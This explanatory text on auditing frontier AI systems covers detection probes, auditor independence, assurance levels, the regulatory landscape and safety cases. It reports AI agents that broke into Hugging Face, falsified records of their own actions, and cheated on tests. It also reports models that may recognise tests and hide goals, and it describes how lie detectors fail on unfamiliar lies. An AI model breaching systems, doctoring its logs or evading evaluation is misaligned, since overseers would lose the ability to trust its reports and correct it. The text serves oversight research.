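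In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that models already had instead of planting flaws. For example, the open model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI predictor whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor saw the original conversation and, in some trials, could also use one of three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three kinds had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated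 whether one caused the other.

This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to rely on these tools, but its scope is limited. The predictor could read activations but not change them, which ruled out methods such as activation patching. The behaviours were mostly ordinary mistakes that the models had no incentive to hide. An auditor with black-box access could also have answered each question directly by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. A complete investigation of one behaviour cost only $1 to $2.

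### Trading access against data and computing power

Besides better access, an auditor can ask for more data, meaning more queries to the model, and more computing power. Goyal and colleagues compared the benefit of better access with that of the other two, measuring computing power by the size of the detector. They varied all three together in three audit tasks. In each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, then tested it on new cases.

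| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

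In the first task, which was about fairness, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor can estimate the gap from the model's outputs alone. For the same reason, an auditor who wants to estimate the file agent's deletion rate should ask for more real tasks before asking for the weights.

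In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query but returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for Epic's sepsis model. In this task, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen swapped answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

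Probes given only the model's prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction improved the average result by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output improved it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more information about which input the model had actually processed. After about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

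The dishonest developer in this experiment handed over genuine internal activity, but for the wrong input. A developer who also faked the activity would be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers consistently to be more difficult than changing one answer, but they did not test this.

The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model's instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The probe was given the question and the answer, but not the instructions.

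With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92, so access to one layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. With both one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Once the probe had the layer nearest the output, each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

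The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without any internal information, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so full access helped much more with Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access requirement based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

#### Lies that the detector has not met

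These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge of something after a user revealed a harmful purpose. On these, the average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes performed close to chance on two of the models.

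More training data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and access to hidden layers did the same for some kinds of lie. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model lied for some other reason.

This is a serious problem for absence claims. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no labelled examples of the lies it would produce, so they must train the probe on other kinds of lie. If an audit relies on a lie detector, its report should state which kinds of lie the detector has caught and how it performed on kinds left out of its training.

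Goyal and colleagues' exact figures should not be treated as general exchange rates between access, data and computing power. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and better probes might get more out of the same resources. But the experiments support the paper's main recommendation, that audit rules should specify all three together for each type of claim.

### Giving access without giving the model away

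Developers refuse deeper access for three main reasons. It could expose trade secrets, such as how they built and trained the model. It could reveal personal information, which training data and user logs can contain. It could also let someone steal the weights. Seth and Sankarapu add that the methods auditors use to find the parts of a model that make it refuse requests could also help an attacker disable those parts.

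These are good reasons not to send an auditor a copy of the model, but weaker reasons for allowing nothing beyond ordinary queries. As Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders have already used query access to work out some characteristics of commercial models, extract training data and train imitations. Refusing white-box access doesn't remove these risks, so the developer should compare the extra risk from an audit with the risk it already accepts from its customers.

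The simplest compromise is to give the auditor less access. If one hidden layer provides most of the benefit for a particular claim, the developer could provide an interface that returns that layer's activations and keep the weights private. The auditor would first need to show, on open models, that one layer is enough for that claim. With this access, the auditor would not be able to retrain the model or disable parts of it.

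Auditors can also work on the developer's premises and computers, so that the weights never leave the building. This allows deeper investigation and protects the model well, but the developer may still limit what the auditors can run. For instance, when the evaluator METR worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it could not query the main model involved.

A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data that neither the operator nor the auditor can copy out. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which the developer makes a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of internal evidence:

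- a linear probe that detects when a prompt calls for a refusal;
- a patching experiment that identifies the parts of the model responsible for refusing;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

The auditor would repeat each analysis inside the enclave, with a fixed amount of computing power, and publish the result even if the evidence did not hold up. An independent body would set minimum standards beforehand, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that this standard needs to cover unfamiliar cases, since their lie detectors would easily have met it on familiar lies but failed it on unfamiliar ones.

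The proposal is better suited to confirming a developer's evidence than to discovering something the developer missed or concealed. The auditor would mostly run the developer's published code, and the computing limit is partly meant to prevent open-ended searching. But the successful teams in the auditing games had to search, because they didn't know what they were looking for. An auditor who needs to do the same should negotiate a separate allowance of time and computing power.

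Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they report that running a model with 405 billion or more in an enclave is still too slow or expensive. To compare a model with its version from before safety training, the developer must also reveal that earlier version, which it may consider even more sensitive. An auditor who needs internal evidence about the largest commercial models will therefore usually have to work on the developer's own computers.

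## Who carries out the audit and why their word should count

An auditor who has to work on the developer's computers needs the developer's continued permission. The developer often also chooses and pays the auditor. A buyer who reads that independent auditors found no wrongful deletions therefore has to ask whether those auditors would have reported a bad result.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a developer and would normally keep the contract for another five years, but an unfavourable report would cut its chance of keeping the contract to 50%. Reporting honestly on a bad product then costs the firm $250,000 on average. If a false pass would cost it $2 million when discovered, a firm that cared only about money would report honestly only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 12.5%. Reformers can reduce the cost of honesty by having someone other than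 the developer choose the auditor, or make discovery more likely by having someone repeat the auditor's work.

Few auditors reason this coldly, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the bias may be unconscious. An audit of the file-deletion agent involves many small judgements, such as whether an instruction to clear out old drafts covered last week's draft. An auditor who gives the client the benefit of the doubt each time could report no failures instead of seven without lying.

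Even an unpaid evaluator has a conflict of interest if it wants to test next year's models. It needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access, so it may soften its criticism.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to be audited, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the plants.

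The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations, 233 of them moved to a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring the pollution properly;
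- an independent agency revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements (a "back-check");
- in the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues call that system "largely corrupted". Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false report of compliance. The plants in the new system also reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass.

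This is unusually strong evidence because the plants were randomly assigned to the two groups, which makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other important way. But every treated plant got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

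### What carries over to AI

The basic incentive is the same in AI, but three features of the Gujarat system would be hard to reproduce.

Back-checks worked there because a second agency could go to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. The file-deletion claim could be checked in a similar way. Suppose an auditor reports 300,000 clean tasks for an agent that actually fails once in 10,000. A second auditor who ran only 30,000 tasks would expect three failures and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the agent actually failed once in 50,000 tasks, twice the claimed limit, that chance would fall to 45%. Small back-checks are therefore good at exposing gross misreporting but can easily miss a modest breach. The second auditor could also regrade the first one's saved records, which would cost less and reveal lenient grading.

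A claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder to back-check, because nobody knows whether it is true. An overseer could instead plant flaws in some of the models the auditor receives, as researchers do in auditing games, and count how many the auditor finds.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can do one another's work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. These organisations also specialise, Apollo in deception and the non-profit SecureBio in biological risks. If only two organisations can test a model for deception, choosing between them at random changes little. Hiring more people is difficult because developers often lure qualified people away with lucrative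 offers, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

Gujarat also had legal limits on emissions, so an honest reading showed whether a plant was within them. AI auditors have no agreed, detailed criteria. If an honest auditor finds that an agent wrongly deletes files in one in 20,000 tasks, no rule determines whether the agent passes, and the developer may face no penalty if it fails. Better incentives could make AI auditors more truthful without making AI systems any safer, unless buyers or regulators act on what the auditors report.

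### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the audit rather than the safety of the product. A high-level audit can therefore show with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of each level's cost and readiness, though they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Cost and readiness |
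|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, usually for a few weeks, through its programming interface and with safety classifiers on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000; already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months; internal safety arguments, decision records and staff interviews | That the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
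| AAL-3 (high) | All models, including their weights and training data, and any process or decision, over several years | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 (very high) | The same, plus the hardware, with surprise inspections and several separate teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade detection | Several million dollars a year; not yet feasible |

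For the file-deletion agent, an AAL-1 auditor could run the 300,000 tasks but would have to accept the developer's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would confirm that the tested and deployed versions match, and would rerun some of the developer's own tests to see whether it had published only the favourable ones. An AAL-3 auditor could also look for versions the developer had not mentioned, such as one with broader permissions for a large customer.

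AAL-4 is meant for a developer that is actively trying to cheat. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They admit that a very sceptical party would not accept even AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

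The levels differ largely in how far the auditors look beyond the product. An audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company may control its best-known product well but not an internal research model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out when an agent breaks them into steps. Strong safeguards on the public product also do little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without them.

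This is a good argument for auditing whole companies when the worry is catastrophic misuse or theft, but it matters less to a firm that only wants to know whether one agent will delete its files. That firm may learn more from an AAL-1 audit of the exact product it uses than from an AAL-2 audit that spreads the same effort across the developer's governance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. One of the main obstacles is that auditors cannot easily tell whether a company has shown them everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a memory stick. Even to rule out a large secret training run, auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's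 computing use.

### Paying, accrediting and inspecting the auditors

The simplest independence rules limit what an auditor may own and earn. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and they want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want to keep auditing separate from consulting, since a firm that helped design a safeguard has a reason to find that it works.

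Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This rule is hard to follow in frontier AI because very few companies build it. A firm whose only clients were six of these companies would get about 17% of its income from each on average, so at least one would exceed even the higher limit. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. The firm could also take work from smaller AI companies, or the limit could be higher for this industry, since Brundage and colleagues leave the number open.

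Such rules still let the developer pick the auditor. Suppose a bad product has a 30% chance of passing any one audit. A developer that quietly commissions three separate audits and publishes the best result has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass. Standard contract terms would make this harder, particularly if they required the parties to disclose every audit when it began.

Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as other possible sources of payment for audits. The regulator's fund would be closest to the Gujarat arrangement. Insurers have reason to want accurate results, because they may have to pay a claim if an auditor misses a fault. But an insurer loses nothing from harm that its policy excludes or that exceeds the policy's limit, so it may have little reason to pay for investigating the worst outcomes. The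 paper doesn't recommend a particular funding arrangement, though it urges progress by the end of 2026 and would require outside payment at AAL-3.

Accreditation is meant to help buyers, who can't otherwise tell whether an auditor is competent. The proposed scheme would certify basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole report. This would bring in academics and recent employees of AI companies, whose skills are badly needed but who may have conflicts of interest.

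Someone must also be able to withdraw accreditation. In the United States, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit public companies, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. It could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit, much like a back-check in Gujarat, and fine or disqualify auditors who broke the rules.

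The AI industry or the auditors might gain influence over this body, so the proposal gives many of the board's seats to people from outside both industries. It also suggests letting several governments appoint and remove members, which could make the body more credible internationally but slower to create, since it would need new laws in more than one country. Until then, investors, insurers and customers would have to supply the pressure.

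Auditors also need protection. A company whose share price falls after an unfavourable report could sue the small non-profit that published it, and outside researchers can lose their accounts for testing a product in ways its terms forbid. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbour" for people who test in good faith and follow agreed practices. They warn that it must not result in neither the developer nor the auditor being liable when an audited product causes harm.

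The people who make these proposals have interests of their own. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a research institute that promotes external auditing. Kahn reports that AVERI does not intend to conduct audits, but that its funders include an AI insurance company and employees of frontier AI companies. Some of his co-authors on the paper work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that evaluate AI systems and could gain work if audits became compulsory. These interests do not refute the argument, which the Gujarat results partly support, but buyers should hold advocates of auditing to the same standard of disclosure as auditors.

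### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

OpenAI invited outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, which makes it a good test of these ideas. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to answer seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why.

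They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Even if all three had been there every day and done nothing else, each would have had to read about 70 very long records a day to cover them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

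The agreement left out several things that a customer of OpenAI might want to know. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after the period under investigation. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

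As Goyal and colleagues point out, the investigators could not query the main model involved. They could read what it had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different circumstances. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR could disclose the terms of the agreement, and it states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. Such a statement is a useful safeguard when confidentiality is unavoidable, because readers can rely on someone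 who has seen the full version to judge whether the cuts matter.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The investigators write that this pressure affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A central fund would not have removed the pressure, which came from METR's need for access rather than from a fee.

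The visits also show that a persistent auditor can obtain fuller records. OpenAI had planned for two days, but it invited the investigators back after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again after their second draft noted that the data was incomplete. It eventually supplied more comprehensive records. But it did so voluntarily, and an auditor with a contract for only two days could not have insisted.

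Independence rules do not address tampering by the AI system itself. Some of the agents had worked out how to falsify their own records by making it look as though they had run a different command. METR found such falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to consider whether the system has altered the evidence, even when the developer is honest.

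METR did not give its work an assurance level, and an investigation of one incident is not a full audit. Six days is shorter than even a typical AAL-1 audit. The report is good evidence about how the agents behaved in the records METR read, including some findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It gives little reason to be confident that OpenAI has fixed the causes, which METR was not asked to examine.

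### New York City's hiring audits

A legal duty to have an audit can fail if nobody checks who has complied. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and employers who break it face civil penalties.

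In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller calling enforcement "ineffective" and lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints among the reasons.

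The comptroller's review in effect rechecked the regulator's work, and the gap between 17 and one is much too large for borderline cases alone to explain. However, the comptroller reported potential violations and did not establish that each employer had broken the law. Thirty-two companies are also too few to estimate how many employers across the city comply.

The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. If a company's website has no bias audit, an applicant can't tell whether the company doesn't use AI in hiring or is ignoring the law. The employers with the most to hide are therefore the hardest to catch, and a department that waits for complaints will receive few about tools applicants don't know exist. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

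A similar duty for frontier AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because there are so few developers that a regulator could keep a public list of which companies owed an audit and when. It would be much harder to find out whether a developer had left an internal system out of its audit.

### What developers have to do now

The most immediate commitment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the government and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside assessment of the companies' safety controls. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed dates for carrying it out. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety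 of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies settle the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess.

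Two commentaries by people whose firms sell this kind of audit criticise the accord for lacking rules about auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Their support for accreditation should be treated with some caution, because established firms would profit from strict entry requirements. But the omissions they describe are real, and the second argument applies Akerlof's reasoning about used cars to audits.

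The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to imposing a duty. Signing is voluntary, but developers who comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must undergo independent external evaluation, including after release, at least as far as they can find qualified assessors. That exception could be important because so few assessors are available. The code also requires developers of models that might pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Most leading developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

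California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, covering death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation and did not trigger the duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to a guide by the compliance vendor GLACIS, it sets safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that existing laws generally require companies to have safety and security policies but contain few rules about how good those policies must be. They see compulsory audits as something legislators could add to such laws.

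A discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would go further. The June 2026 draft includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, but it is not law. For now, a buyer in the United States who wants an independent audit of a frontier model will usually have to ask for it in the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments also require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence.

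### Whether weak audits do more harm than good

Sceptics worry that a weak audit is worse than none, because it lends credibility to an unsafe product. Suppose 80% of products are good, and a lenient auditor passes 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A pass then raises the chance that a product is good from 80% to only about 84%. By Coleman's rule, that justifies relying on the product if the loss from failure is up to about five times the gain. A buyer who took the pass to mean a 95% chance would accept a loss of up to 19 times the gain. If the loss fell between those two limits, the audit would make this buyer worse off by encouraging a bet they should refuse.

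The danger grows when a developer receives something in return for the audit. Some people have proposed shielding AI companies from lawsuits if they agree to outside audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would make almost everyone worse off. The public would give up the protection of the courts for very little information.

Even an honest audit can mislead when its scope is narrow. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to examine only a few safety controls and issues a favourable report. Customers then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system, and the developer has no reason to correct them.

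Supporters of auditing reply that these are reasons to state clearly how much each audit can be trusted. Under the proposal of Brundage and colleagues, every report would state its assurance level, its scope, and anything the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. In the example above, a buyer who knew that the auditor passed 70% of bad products could work out the 84% and act accordingly.

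That reply is persuasive for insurers and large companies, which employ people to read such reports, but weaker for the public. A consumer who sees "independently audited" on a website is unlikely to look up what AAL-1 means, and the word "audited" may overstate what was done. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Calling it a "limited review" in public would have little downside and would make the misunderstanding less likely.

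A grade also helps only if auditors award it honestly. An auditor who wants to please a client could overlook a failure or, just as easily, grade three weeks of testing as AAL-2, and no official body exists yet to correct the grade. Until one does, a buyer can check the report for what AAL-2 requires, such as months of work, interviews with staff and proof that the tested version is the one on sale.

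## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to rely

A company that wants to use the file-deletion agent may have a test result, an auditor's report and some evidence from inside the model. It still has to judge how strongly they support the claim together, because a weakness in one can undermine the others. For example, 300,000 tests without a failure mean little if nobody can confirm that the tested version is the one on sale.

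Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assurance as justifying claims "so that it is rational to believe them", and so that later experience is very likely to confirm them.

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

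A safety case divides a top claim into subclaims, which may be divided further until each rests on evidence such as a test record. It also includes an argument for why the subclaims together establish the top claim. The table sketches a case for the claim that the agent wrongly deletes or overwrites files in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
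| The agent completed 300,000 test tasks without a failure | Comparison of the folders before and after each task | The grader compares only file names, so it misses overwritten files |
| The test tasks resemble customers' tasks | A random draw from last spring's requests | Customers have since begun to use the agent on shared folders |
| The agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Paired runs with and without signs of a test | The model recognises both as tests and doesn't mention it |
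| The tested version is the one on sale | The developer's release records | One large customer has a version with broader permissions |

The argument depends on all four subclaims, so the doubts about them add up. If each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 12%. A buyer who needs to be 90% sure of the top claim may therefore have to reject a case in which every subclaim is 97% likely.

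A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine the argument. Philosophers, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's complaint about a lost folder. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the grader's inability to detect overwritten files. Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because nothing in the results looks wrong.

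The best person to look for defeaters is someone who would be pleased to find one. They go through the case step by step and ask how the evidence could be right and the claim still false. The developer can then fix the product, narrow the claim, or rule the defeater out with new evidence, for example by planting overwritten files and checking that the grader finds them. If it can do none of these, it should leave the defeater in the document and lower its confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no credible new information would overturn it.

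Safety cases for conventional systems have an advantage here because engineers understand the design in detail. If someone was already 95% confident that a program contained no faults, then after 1,000 hours without a failure they can expect about 10,000 more failure-free hours. Without that prior confidence, the same record gives only even odds of another 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation conservative Bayesian inference. They consider it infeasible to understand today's AI well enough to gain the same advantage. They advise relying as little as possible on the model's good behaviour and basing the safety case on simpler systems that guard it.

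For the file agent, that could mean software that keeps every deleted or overwritten file for 30 days. The case would then hardly depend on whether the model recognises tests. This approach works less well for claims about refusing harmful requests, because a guard would have to judge which requests are harmful and would probably use AI to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty for guards that must perceive their surroundings, and expect most real systems to rely partly on guards and partly on the AI itself.

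### What outside reviewers have disputed

AI developers have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the case also covered future models within a specified scope.

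Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, based on four claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the case claim by claim and rates the reasoning separately from whether the reviewers agree.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | Reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to have produced dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
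| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| It is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under monitoring | Significant issues | Agree |

The reviewers accepted that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but they were unsure whether it would have found any that existed. A familiar undercutting defeater remained, which was that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic argued that it generated fresh test scenarios for each run, but METR expected the model to recognise these as artificial too, and wanted to know how often it did so and how that changed its behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own tests,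 for example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it tested the two models somewhat differently. None of this misbehaviour was very severe, but it suggested that the assessment could miss other problems.

Another dispute concerned a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on them. Either way, it did not think a survey of this size would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

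METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

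METR agreed in the end that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report from the same month, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. Among other faults, that report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

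In both reviews, some of the evidence that persuaded the reviewers did not exist on the day of release, so someone deciding before release would have had a weaker case than the reviewers' agreement suggests. A reader should check whether a reviewer endorses the argument or only its conclusion.

The disagreements continued over Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic's report itself lists several ways its case could fail, including that the models may be better at covert action, or more often aware of being tested, than Anthropic believes. Listing these is good practice, and it shows how much the case depends on the models being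 bad at hiding misbehaviour, because several parts of it treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there was none.

### Putting a probability on the claim

Suppose the company would lose nine times as much if the claim about the file agent failed as it would gain if the claim held. By Coleman's rule, it should rely on the claim only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true.

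Suppose also that before the audit it considers the claim 70% likely to be true. Call an agent "sound" if it meets the claim. A careful audit passes 95% of sound agents and 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 such agents, 700 are sound, of which 665 pass, and 300 are unsound, of which 60 pass. The probability that an agent is sound, given that it passed, is therefore

665 / (665 + 60) ≈ 0.92

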